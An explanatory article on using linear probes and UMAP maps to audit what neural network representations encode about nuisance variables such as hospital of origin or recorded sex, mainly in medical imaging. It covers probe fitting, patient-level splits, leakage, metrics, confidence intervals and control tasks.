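# Linear probes and UMAP maps as tests of what a network's representations encode, and what they show about bias

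## What the two diagnostics are and the four claims they are used to support

A trained neural network turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers before it makes a prediction. Linear probes and UMAP maps are methods for examining those numbers. People who audit networks for bias use these methods to check whether the numbers contain information that the prediction should not depend on, such as which hospital made an image or the patient's sex. Both methods take little compute and work with almost any kind of network. Much of the evidence about them comes from medical imaging, because hospitals record who the patient was and where the image came from.

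Some networks are trained to detect cancer in images of tissue. To make an image, a laboratory preserves a piece of tumour, slices it, stains the slice with purple and pink dyes, and scans the glass slide. The scan is too large to process whole, so software cuts it into tiles, and the network converts each tile into a vector, typically of about a thousand numbers. The trained network, held fixed, is the encoder. The vector it produces for one input at a chosen layer is the representation of that input, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. A small final component, the prediction layer, computes a weighted sum of the numbers to predict, for instance, whether the tile contains tumour. Many laboratories now download a ready-made encoder (a "foundation model", trained on a very large collection of images) and train only the prediction layer.

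Nothing in this arrangement prevents the vector from encoding which hospital a slide came from. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) attributes visible differences between hospitals' slides to how the laboratory preserves the tissue, the recipe and timing of the stains, the calibration of the scanner, and the mix of patients. Together these differences form a site signature. Howard and colleagues trained networks to identify the hospital that had submitted a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour images. The networks reached an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks given only the patients' clinical characteristics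 averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between the hospitals' patients explain relatively little of the signature.

For the task of finding tumour, the hospital is a nuisance variable, a property of the input or its origin that the task should not depend on. It can still help a network score well. If one hospital treats mostly advanced cancers, a network that recognises its stain can predict "advanced" and usually be right. Such a cue is called a shortcut: it predicts the label in the training data but fails where the correlation is absent, as it may be in slides from other hospitals. When Howard and colleagues put all of each hospital's slides in either the training or the test data, AUROC fell by 0.069 on average across 58 clinical and genetic features.

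A linear probe is a simple classifier that an auditor trains on an encoder's representations to predict a chosen variable, without changing the encoder. The auditor gathers the vectors of many tiles, labels each with its hospital, and fits one set of weights per hospital so that the weighted sum of a vector's numbers tends to be highest for the correct hospital. The probe score is the probe's accuracy or AUROC on tiles not used in the fitting. If the score is above chance, the hospital is linearly decodable.

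The UMAP algorithm assigns every vector a point on a plane and tries to keep vectors that are close neighbours in the latent space close together on the resulting map. Ordinary UMAP receives no hospital labels, so the auditor colours the points by hospital afterwards. Islands of a single colour suggest that the encoder arranges tiles by hospital, and well-mixed colours suggest that it does not. An older method, t-SNE, serves the same purpose. The literature uses "embedding" for both the vector and the map. A probe is trained to predict the hospital specifically, whereas a map shows whatever dominates the neighbourhoods, which may be something else.

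### Origins and spread into bias audits

Neither method began as a test for bias. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used probes to study what each layer of a network contributes. They compared probes to thermometers because probes take readings at many points in the network without affecting it. Their probes mostly predicted the same categories that the network was learning. In ResNet-50, a network for recognising objects in photographs, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first of sixteen blocks to 31% after the last. Alain and Bengio added that probes could be trained on other labels to test whether information about any chosen factor is present at a given point, and bias audits rely on this use.

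*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) presents its algorithm as a general tool for visualising data and reducing its dimensions, faster than t-SNE and arguably better at preserving large-scale structure. The algorithm was not designed specifically for studying fairness or for use in hospitals. Biologists, materials scientists and machine-learning researchers were already using early versions of the software when the paper appeared.

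In pathology, the two tools entered bias research through the problem that networks can identify which hospital a slide came from. Howard and colleagues published a UMAP map of 1,006 breast cancer slides, on which the tiles ran from mostly purple to mostly pink. The network behind the map had been trained to predict the hospital, so the map shows what distinguishes hospitals but not whether a network trained on cancer would encode the same features. *Biased data, biased AI* came closer to an audit of existing encoders, using 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions and vectors from two networks trained for other purposes. A slide's origin could be predicted with 70% accuracy from the vectors of a network trained on non-medical pictures, and with more than 86% accuracy from those of a network with the same structure trained to classify cancers.

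Chest X-ray research did the same with patients' attributes instead of hospitals. Gichoya and colleagues froze a disease-detection network, put a new prediction layer on top, and found that it could learn to predict race. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* used projections, including t-SNE, to compare how two encoders distribute 127,118 radiographs by biologic sex and race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* fitted a linear probe for sex, age and race, and had three radiologists predict the same attributes from the same 480 X-rays. Sildnes, Shvetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images*, provide software that runs the probe and the map together during training. They note that UMAP plots have become a common way to show that a model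 is fairer, but concede that an unbiased model can also produce a high probe score and a clustered map.

### Four claims

That concession makes sense once one separates the claims that people use these results to support. There are four:

1. The variable is encoded. The representation contains information about it, in whatever form.
2. The variable is linearly decodable. A linear probe predicts it above chance on new cases.
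3. The task prediction uses the variable. Changing or removing the information about it changes the model's prediction.
4. There is a subgroup gap. The model performs its task worse for one group of people than for another.

A probe score is direct evidence of whether an attribute can be linearly decoded from a network's representations. A UMAP map whose colours separate is looser evidence that the representations encode the attribute. Neither method involves the prediction layer, so neither can show on its own that the network uses the attribute or that there is a gap between subgroups.

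A toy encoder that gives each tile only two numbers shows that a tile's hospital can be encoded without being linearly decodable. Suppose half the tiles come from hospital A and half from hospital B. At A the two numbers are always equal, and are both +1 or both −1 equally often. At B they are always +1 and −1, in either order equally often. The hospital is encoded, because the product of the two numbers is always +1 at A and −1 at B. But a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers, and its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights. Alain and Bengio make the same point with a photograph of a lion. The file printed as raw computer code holds at least as much information as the displayed picture, but a person could recognize the lion in time to run only from the picture.

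With a different encoder, the first number might be +3 for tumour and −3 for healthy tissue, while the second records the stain, +1 at hospital A and −1 at hospital B. The hospital is then linearly decodable, because a probe can identify it from the second number without error. But if the prediction layer gives that number a weight of zero and predicts tumour whenever the first is positive, the prediction does not use the hospital. Restaining every slide from B to match A's would not change any diagnosis.

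This also works when the two kinds of information do not sit in separate numbers. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, show this with points that differ in colour and shape, arranged so that telling the colours apart takes both coordinates and telling the shapes apart takes both in a different combination. A probe for shape, trained on the features that serve for colour, scores perfectly, although shape is irrelevant to colour. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a probe's success is not sufficient evidence that a network uses the information, and that even how high the probe scores does not help settle whether it does.

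Now suppose the prediction layer adds the two numbers and calls a tile "tumour" when the sum is above zero. Tumour tiles score 4 at hospital A and 2 at hospital B, while healthy tiles score −2 and −4. Restaining a tile from B with A's stain raises its score by 2, so the prediction uses the hospital. Yet every tile falls on the correct side of zero, so patients at both hospitals get equally good diagnoses and there is no subgroup gap. A gap would appear if a third hospital joined whose pale stain gave a second number of −4, because its tumour tiles would score −1 and the model would miss them all.

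A later claim among the four can be true when an earlier one is false. Suppose the prediction layer ignores the stain, as before, but hospital B's patients come in earlier, with smaller tumours that the encoder often confuses with healthy tissue. The model then does worse for B's patients without using the hospital, and removing the stain from the vectors would not help them. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured decodability, dependence and subgroup gaps on the same representations and found that the three did not always occur together. Researchers still disagree about how much encoding itself matters. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* treats it as a source of fairness gaps, while Gupta, Stanley and colleagues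 (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found that the layers which encoded race most weakly gave the largest gaps.

Encoding can still be harmful. *HERO* (2026), which presents an encoder for pathology, warns that any model built on an encoder inherits the centre, scanner and stain information stored in its vectors. The model does inherit this information, but whether its prediction layer gives it any weight depends largely on the data used to train that layer. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained slide classifiers on data in which the hospital and the class to be predicted were increasingly correlated. They found that hospital information did reach the predictions, to a degree that depended on the encoder and on the method for combining tiles into a prediction for the slide. Decodable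 hospital information is therefore a hazard, and one would expect a classifier to use it when hospital and label are correlated in the training data.

Two audits can both report "bias" but have found different things, because researchers define the word differently. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, define it as a disparity in performance between subgroups, which is the fourth claim. Sildnes and colleagues call a model biased when it relies on non-clinical features, which is the third claim.

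### When a variable counts as a nuisance

Whether a variable is a nuisance depends on the task. Among older people, women break their hips more often than men of the same age, largely because they lose more bone after the menopause. Sex is therefore useful for estimating a patient's risk of hip fracture over the next ten years, and a model that ignored it would give worse estimates for both sexes. Sex is less relevant to deciding whether an X-ray shows a broken hip, because any fracture is in the image. A model that relies on sex for this task will tend to miss faint fractures in men. The same probe score for sex would therefore be unremarkable in the risk model but a reason to test the X-ray model further.

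Dombrowski and colleagues give similar examples. Melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin, and breast cancer is more common in women, so a model that discards skin tone or sex could become less accurate. They distinguish attributes that are inherently related to the disease from those that just happen to correlate with it in the data. We should expect a model to lose little accuracy by becoming independent of the attribute only in the second case.

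The distinction is clear in principle but often hard to apply. A site signature includes the effects of the scanner, which has no bearing on the tumour, but it also includes real differences between the patients each hospital treats. A program that checks whether laboratories stain their slides consistently has to measure the signature itself. An auditor has to decide what the task is allowed to depend on before fitting a probe, because a probe score can't determine that.

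Recorded sex is the category in a patient's file, usually male or female and usually based on an observation of the body at birth. Gender is a matter of identity and social role. X-rays and tissue slides carry traces of the body, so a probe that succeeds on medical images has most likely picked up something close to recorded sex, whatever the label column is called. Glocker and colleagues and Kim and colleagues write "biological sex", Howard and colleagues write "gender", and Sildnes and colleagues write "gender labels". It is safest to keep each study's term and treat it as a column name. A probe trained on text can pick up gender without any trace of a body, because pronouns and first names mark gender.

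## Training a linear probe for site or gender

An auditor who wants to know whether hospital or sex is linearly decodable works through six steps:

1. Choose a layer of the encoder and a way of pooling its output into one vector per case.
2. Run every image or text through the encoder once and store the vectors with their labels.
3. Divide the patients (or speakers, or authors) into training, validation and test groups.
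4. Standardise the vectors, using means and standard deviations from the training group only.
5. Fit the probe on the training group, using the validation group to choose any settings.
6. Score the probe once on the test group, with an interval that reflects the number of patients.

The procedure takes little compute. Most mistakes occur in steps 3 and 6, and they produce a score that is too high or looks far more certain than it is.

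### Choosing the layer and the pooling

The natural place to probe in a bias audit is the last vector before the prediction layer, because the prediction is computed from it. Kim and colleagues probed the final layer of each of their chest X-ray encoders, and *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* probed the layer just before the last for sex, age and race. Probing earlier layers as well shows where in the network the information becomes linearly decodable.

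A layer usually produces more than one vector per case. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, produces a grid of vectors, one for each region. A vision transformer produces one for each square patch and usually an extra summary vector, the CLS token. A language model produces one for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Pooling reduces these to one vector per case. Kim and colleagues averaged the grid for convolutional networks and used the CLS token for transformers.

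Whether a probe is trained on the CLS token or on patch vectors can decide the result. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, made tiny changes to chest X-rays, such as a blurred square a few pixels wide, and trained linear probes to tell altered images from clean ones. With the CLS token, AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.524. When they averaged only the patch vectors that overlapped the change, from the same run of the network, AUROC was close to 1. Pooling a whole image into one vector might also lose a small letter that a hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays, whereas a stain should survive because it colours the whole tile.

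Pooling is usually necessary. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) trained probes to predict 126 combinations of race, age and gender from representations of face photographs. An early layer of ResNet-50 produces about 800,000 numbers per photograph, so a probe with 126 outputs would have needed 101 million weights, but they had at most about 14,500 training photographs. They therefore shrank each layer's grid to 8 by 8 before fitting the probes. Even then, the probes on most middle layers did far better on the training photographs than on new ones.

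### Fitting the probe

Let x be a stored vector. For each number in x, the auditor subtracts its mean in the training group and divides by its standard deviation there to get the standardised vector z. Without this step, the penalty introduced below would fall hardest on numbers with a small range, because they need large weights to have any influence. The auditor uses only the training group for these statistics so that the test cases don't influence the fit. In *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?*, Ndubuisi (2026) predicted gene activity from the vectors of 285 breast cancer patients and kept the test cases out of the fit by fitting all preprocessing separately within each training fold.

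For a variable with two categories, such as recorded sex, the usual probe is logistic regression. It turns a weighted sum of the numbers into a probability:

p(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b)))

Here w holds one weight per number, w·z is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Fitting means finding the w and b that make the following quantity as small as possible, where y is 1 for one category and 0 for the other, and the sum runs over the training cases:

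½‖w‖² − C Σ [y log p(z) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(z))]

Training the probe minimizes a combination of an L2 penalty and the log loss. The penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, and it discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training data with extreme weights. The log loss is large when the probe gives the correct category a low probability. The manual page for scikit-learn's widely used `sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression` describes C as the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty, and gives 1.0 as the default. The log loss grows with the number of cases while the penalty does not, so C = 1 restrains the probe more with 500 cases than with 100,000. Rather than rely on the default, it is better to try values across several orders of magnitude and keep the one that does best on the validation patients.

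With more than two categories, such as five hospitals, each hospital k gets its own weights and constant, and the softmax function turns the five sums into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(k | z) = exp(wₖ·z + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·z + bⱼ)

The quantity to minimise becomes ½ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖² − C Σ log P(correct hospital | z). For vectors of 1,000 numbers, the probe has 5 × 1,001 = 5,005 adjustable values. With two categories, the softmax reduces to the first formula, where w is the difference between the two sets of weights.

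Some studies instead freeze the network and train a new prediction layer on the images. This is the same probe. For an image, the new layer computes softmax(W f(image) + b), where f is the encoder. Nothing in f changes during training, so f(image) is the same vector on every pass and only W and b can move. The loss is then exactly the function of W and b that the auditor would compute from stored vectors, and with the same penalty it has the same minimum. It is also convex, meaning that it has a single valley, so any sound training method that runs for long enough ends at the same fit. Standardising does not spoil the equivalence, because weights on z can be rewritten as weights on x:

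w·((x − μ)/s) + b = (w/s)·x + (b − w·(μ/s))

Sildnes and colleagues say their software works with any network that outputs vectors because of this equivalence. The equivalence no longer holds if f(image) changes between passes, for example because the training code crops images at random or keeps updating the network's internal averages.

### Splitting by patient

Two tiles from one patient show the same tumour, often on the same slide, stained on the same day. Each patient has one recorded sex and, in most archives, one hospital, so a probe that can recognise the patient can predict either label without using any feature common to that sex or hospital. If the auditor splits the tiles at random, nearly every patient has tiles in both the training and test sets, and the test score partly measures how well the probe recognises patients from the training set.

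A linear probe can easily separate patients by arbitrary labels. With 50 patients and vectors of 1,000 numbers, there is almost always a weighted sum that is positive for the average vector of every patient in one group and negative for that of every patient in the other, however the patients are divided. An auditor could assign patients to hospitals by coin toss and still find weights that fit. If each patient's tiles lie close together in the latent space, those weights will also work on held-out tiles from the same 50 patients, but they will fail on tiles from anyone else.

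*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* reports nearly the same experiment. The researchers gave subjects random labels and trained networks to predict them from slices of the subjects' brain scans. Test accuracy was 95% when slices were split at random between the training and test sets, but only chance, 50%, when each subject's slices were all in the same set.

Those networks were trained in full, so they could adapt to individual patients more freely than a probe can. The effect is smaller on frozen vectors, but still present. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, used stored vectors to classify images of single blood cells from 73 people as leukaemic or normal. A classifier built from decision trees had an AUROC of 0.920 when the images were split at random and 0.880 when no person's images were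 in both the training and test sets. A support vector machine's AUROC fell by the same amount. These classifiers aren't linear, but like a linear probe, they couldn't change the encoder.

An auditor cannot correct a leaky score by subtracting a standard amount, because the inflation varies widely. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) found that balanced accuracy across four networks was 3 to 5 points higher when slices from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites work in pathology by Bussola and colleagues, who found inflation of up to 41 points. The inflation is probably greatest in datasets with few patients and many similar images of each, as tile datasets tend to be.

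In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) compared the vector of one brain scan with those of all the other scans in the dataset to find the most similar one. For the most revealing of five encoders, the best match came from the same person up to 99% of the time, although the scans were weeks or years apart and the encoder had not been trained to identify people. They then predicted recorded sex, keeping all of a person's scans in either the training set or the test set, and reached balanced accuracies of up to 90.9% on one dataset and 95.5% on the other. Their classifier was a random forest, which is nonlinear, so these results show that sex is encoded but not how well a linear probe could recover it.

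An auditor can easily inherit this mistake by reusing someone else's data split. In a popular public collection of brain tumour scans, 201 of the 1,600 official test images could be traced to an earlier release that recorded patient numbers. According to *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), 192 of those 201 had another slice from the same patient in the training set. An auditor should rebuild the split from patient numbers and check that no patient appears in both the training and test sets.

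For ordinary diagnostic tasks, good practice is to split the data by hospital as well as by patient. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested pathology encoders this way, using folds that shared neither patients nor hospitals. The data for a hospital probe can be split only by patient, because the probe needs training examples from every hospital it will have to identify. The data for a sex probe can be split by hospital too, which also tests whether the traces of sex found at some hospitals carry over to others.

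The same reasoning applies to speech and text. Recordings of one speaker share a voice and often a microphone, and texts by one author share habits and subjects, so all of a speaker's recordings or an author's texts belong on one side of the split. When researchers generate text from templates, texts that share a template or an inserted name also belong on one side. Stratification, which keeps the proportions of the labels the same on each side, is a separate step. Kim and colleagues did both, assigning whole patients at random (70% to training and 15% each to validation and test) while keeping the proportions of the sexes equal across the three sets.

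### Choosing a score

Accuracy is the share of test cases that the probe labels correctly. It is easy to misread when the categories differ in size. If 90% of the tiles come from hospital A and the rest from hospital B, a probe that always outputs A is 90% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies within each category, is 50%.

AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases by predicted probability, so a badly chosen threshold for turning those probabilities into labels cannot lower it. With several hospitals, an auditor can compute AUROC for each hospital against the rest and average the results.

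Cohen's kappa rescales accuracy so that 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The chance term is the sum, over all categories, of each category's share of the true labels times its share of the probe's outputs. With five hospitals of equal size, it is 0.2 whatever the probe outputs. An accuracy of 60% therefore gives κ = (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect accuracy. Sildnes and colleagues report an accuracy of 61.1% and a kappa of 0.51 for the pathology encoder Phikon-v2, which is consistent with this conversion.

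These scores can give very different impressions of a single classifier. Albzour tested the support vector machine on new patients, and 65% of their cell images were leukaemic. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.781 and an accuracy of 72.3%, but calling every cell leukaemic would have given an accuracy of 65%. It caught 93.8% of the leukaemic cells and recognised only 31.8% of the normal ones, so its balanced accuracy was 62.8%, and kappa works out at about 0.3. The AUROC is the highest of these scores relative to guessing because the classifier ranked the cells better than its threshold separated them.

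Kappa also changes with the mix of cases. A probe that is right 80% of the time in each of two categories has a kappa of 0.6 if the categories are equal in size, and about 0.35 if one makes up 90% of the cases. Balanced accuracy is 80% either way. Balanced accuracy or AUROC is therefore safer as the main measure for comparing encoders across datasets. A table showing which hospitals the probe confuses with each other is often more informative than any of these measures.

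### How certain the score is

Suppose the test group has 10,000 tiles, 200 from each of 50 patients, and the probe labels 60% of them correctly. The textbook 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or about 1 percentage point. That formula assumes the 10,000 tiles are independent, but the probe tends to get tiles from the same patient right or wrong together, for instance because the slide has an unusually pale stain.

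Statisticians describe this with the within-patient correlation ρ, which is 0 if a patient's tiles succeed and fail independently and 1 if they all do so together. When every patient contributes m tiles, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 200 and a modest ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.2 = 40.8. The 10,000 tiles then count as 10,000 / 40.8, or about 245, independent cases, and the interval widens to about ±6 points. In the extreme case where ρ is 1, each cluster counts as a single data point, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Intraclass Correlation*, part of an online guide to trial design. The 10,000 tiles would then count as 50 cases, with an interval of about ±14 points.

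Adding more tiles from the same patients hardly helps. Doubling the tiles to 400 per patient raises the effective number from 245 to about 248, and it can't exceed 50 / 0.2 = 250 however many tiles are added. Doubling the number of patients to 100 instead raises it to 490 and narrows the interval to about ±4 points.

In practice, patients contribute unequal numbers of tiles, ρ is unknown, and AUROC and kappa are not simple proportions. The bootstrap handles all three problems if it resamples patients. The auditor draws 50 patients at random from the 50 in the test group, allowing repeats, keeps all the tiles from each patient drawn, and recomputes the score. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Li and Oluwadare made 5,000 such draws, sampling patients separately within each tumour type so that no type could drop out. For a hospital probe, the auditor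 would sample patients within each hospital. Resampling tiles instead of patients, as Sildnes and colleagues did, again assumes that all the tiles are independent.

Albzour's test set held 1,867 cell images from only 28 people. A standard test that treats the images as independent gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁷¹ for the difference in AUROC between the best and worst networks. But when Albzour resampled the 28 people, the networks' 95% intervals overlapped, at 0.767 to 0.934 for the best and 0.468 to 0.797 for the worst. Two models can still differ when their intervals overlap, since a patient who is hard for one is often hard for the other. It is more precise to score both models on the same resampled patients and record the difference each time. Li and Oluwadare did this for their two kinds of split and found a difference of 4.3 points for ResNet-50, with an interval of 2.4 to 6.7.

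Such an interval still treats the fitted probe as fixed. A different set of training patients would have produced different weights, and repeating the split and the fit is the only way to see how much that matters. In Li and Oluwadare's first run, which of two networks performed better depended on the kind of split, but this reversal did not recur when they repeated the work with new random seeds.

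### Probing layer by layer

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, used probes to find where a language model represents gender-associated language. They took real users' chatbot requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles, one with more and one with fewer of the features that sociolinguists associate with women. These features include hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I", and expressive adjectives. For the probing, they also added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. "Gender" here therefore refers to the gender associated with a style or a name, not the user's own gender.

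Van Koevering and Field used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the encoder. This small open model has an input layer, which looks up a fixed vector for each token, and 28 layers above it. At each of these 29 levels, they averaged each prompt's token vectors into one vector of 3,072 numbers, standardised it, and fitted a logistic regression with C = 1. They used 2,068 prompts and five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

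| Level | Style of the request | Gender of the sign-off name |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer (0) | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Layer 5, the peak for both | 0.988 | 0.717 |
| Most later layers | above 0.96 | 0.61 to 0.68 |

Accuracy for style was already 0.962 at layer 1. Krug and Stober found a similar but more gradual rise in their image networks, where probes did worst at the input and output layers and best in the middle.

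Despite the chance-level score, the input layer must encode both style and name, because everything in the later layers is computed from it. Van Koevering and Field's intervention also suggests this. When they replaced the model's internal vectors for one style with those for the other, the swap at layer 0 was among those that changed the predicted next word most. The score is odd even if it only measures linear decodability. An average of word vectors still reflects which words are in the prompt, and the two styles differ in how often they contain words like "maybe" and "we". One would expect a linear probe to detect that difference, so the extraction and fitting at layer 0 deserve a check before anyone builds on the result.

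The 0.717 for names is clearly above chance, but its interpretation depends on how the data were split into folds. Van Koevering and Field describe folds balanced by label and mention no grouping by name or by original request. The names come from a short list of the most common ones, so the same names would recur in training and test data, and the probe could learn each name separately. That would show that the model's vectors distinguish "Mary" from "James", but not that they represent the gender of names in general. If both versions of a request carried the same name, the probe could also label a test prompt by matching its topic to the other version in the training data. Holding out whole names, together with every version of a request, would show whether the score depends on these shortcuts. The peak is also the best of 29 scores on the same folds, so it is slightly inflated; choosing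 the layer on validation data would remove that bias.

A probe could decode the name's gender, but the name had virtually no effect on the model's replies. The style of the request did affect them, and requests with more of the stylistic features associated with women tended to get plainer and less formal text.

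## Checking that a high probe score means what it seems to

Suppose a linear probe identifies the hospital correctly for 90% of tiles from new patients, when guessing would give 50%. The encoder may have learned about hospitals during its training, but the same score could also come from a probe that can fit almost any labels, from information so plain in the images that even an untrained network would preserve it, from a difference between the hospitals' patients, or from a quirk of one dataset. An auditor needs a separate control for each of these alternatives.

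### Probes that can fit any labels

A linear probe on vectors of d numbers has d weights and a constant, so it has d + 1 values to adjust. Take d + 1 cases and label them however you like. Separating them only requires w·x + b = +1 for every case in one category and −1 for every case in the other. That makes d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, and they have a solution whenever the points are in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane (a line when d is 2, a plane when d is 3). In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of N such points a linear classifier can separate:

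C(N) = 2 × Σₖ (N − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d

This equals 2ᴺ, the number of possible labellings, when N is at most d + 1, and exactly half that when N = 2(d + 1). For four points in a plane, for instance, a linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 labellings. One of the two it can't fit is the labelling from the toy encoder, which encoded the hospital in the product of two numbers. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 1,025 cases. Many medical datasets have fewer patients than that, so perfect accuracy on their training data is no evidence that the vectors encode the label.

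Scoring the probe on new patients deals with most of this problem. What remains is luck, which matters when the test group is small, and mistakes in the procedure. A permutation test checks for both. The auditor shuffles the labels among the patients, repeats every later step (standardising, choosing C, picking the best layer, fitting and scoring), and does this many times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

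If 40 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, p is 41/1,000, or 0.041. The centre of the shuffled scores should also be close to 0.5 for AUROC. If it is much higher, information is leaking from the training data into the test data.

The auditor has to shuffle labels between patients, keeping the same label on all tiles from one patient. Shuffling tile by tile can give two tiles from one patient different labels, so recognising the patient no longer helps the probe. A leaky procedure then scores near 0.5 on the shuffled labels and appears sound.

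Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used shuffled labels to check probes that predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. AUROC averaged 0.488, which is about chance. They take this to confirm that the probes detect correctness, but a probe that detects something merely correlated with correctness would also pass, because shuffling breaks every link between vectors and labels, including links through other variables.

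#### Control tasks and selectivity

A harder control keeps some structure in the random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model. Such a probe might simply memorise that "dog" is a noun. To measure how much a probe can memorise, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. Grammar is no help with this control task. The probe has to identify the word and recall its tag. They defined

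selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and over 21 points higher on the random one, so its score on the real task is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. This is a good reason to start with a linear probe, though even the linear probe memorised a great deal.

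A control task in a bias audit needs a unit that recurs in both the training and test data. In Van Koevering and Field's experiment with names at the end of prompts, that unit would be the name. An auditor could give each name a random gender and refit the probe. If accuracy barely fell, the original score would be weak evidence that the representations encode gender. When tissue tiles are split by patient, no test patient appears in the training data, so a control task built on patients should give a chance score whatever the probe. It is more useful to assign random labels by something that still recurs, such as the scanner or the batch of slides stained together.

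*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can exploit position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position is equally useful for predicting the real and shuffled labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. A hospital audit could likewise shuffle hospital labels only among slides of the same cancer type.

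Selectivity is itself open to objection. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that learns a prompt for the model scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A vector that identifies a word also determines that word's random tag, so accuracy on random tags depends partly on how easily the probe can recognise words in the representation, and not only on its capacity to memorise. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on one encoder than for comparing encoders.

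*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still recommends selectivity and treats a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That seems too generous, because a linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 even when Hewitt and Liang put layers with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors.

#### Counting the effort as well as the result

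*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how much a probe has to learn. In its setup, a sender has the vectors and their labels, a receiver has only the vectors, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. Without a probe, sending n labels from K equally likely categories takes n log₂ K bits.

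The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so in the "online" version the two build one as they go. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels at full price. Both then fit the same probe to those labels, use it to encode the next block, refit it on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | vector)

where the sum runs over all the later labels, and each p comes from the probe fitted to the blocks before it. Dividing n log₂ K by L gives the compression, which is higher when the variable is easier to learn from the vectors.

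For example, 1,000 patients might come in equal numbers from two hospitals, with their hospital labels sent in blocks that end at patients 10, 100 and 1,000. The first ten labels take one bit each. With one encoder, a probe trained on those ten patients needs 0.5 bits per label for the next 90, and a probe trained on the first 100 needs 0.1 bits per label for the last 900. The total is 10 + 45 + 90 = 145 bits, a compression of 1,000 / 145 = 6.9. With another encoder, the probes need 0.9 and 0.3 bits per label, so the total is 361 bits and the compression is 2.8. Probes trained on all the patients might reach the same accuracy with both encoders, but the hospital is much easier to find in the first encoder's vectors.

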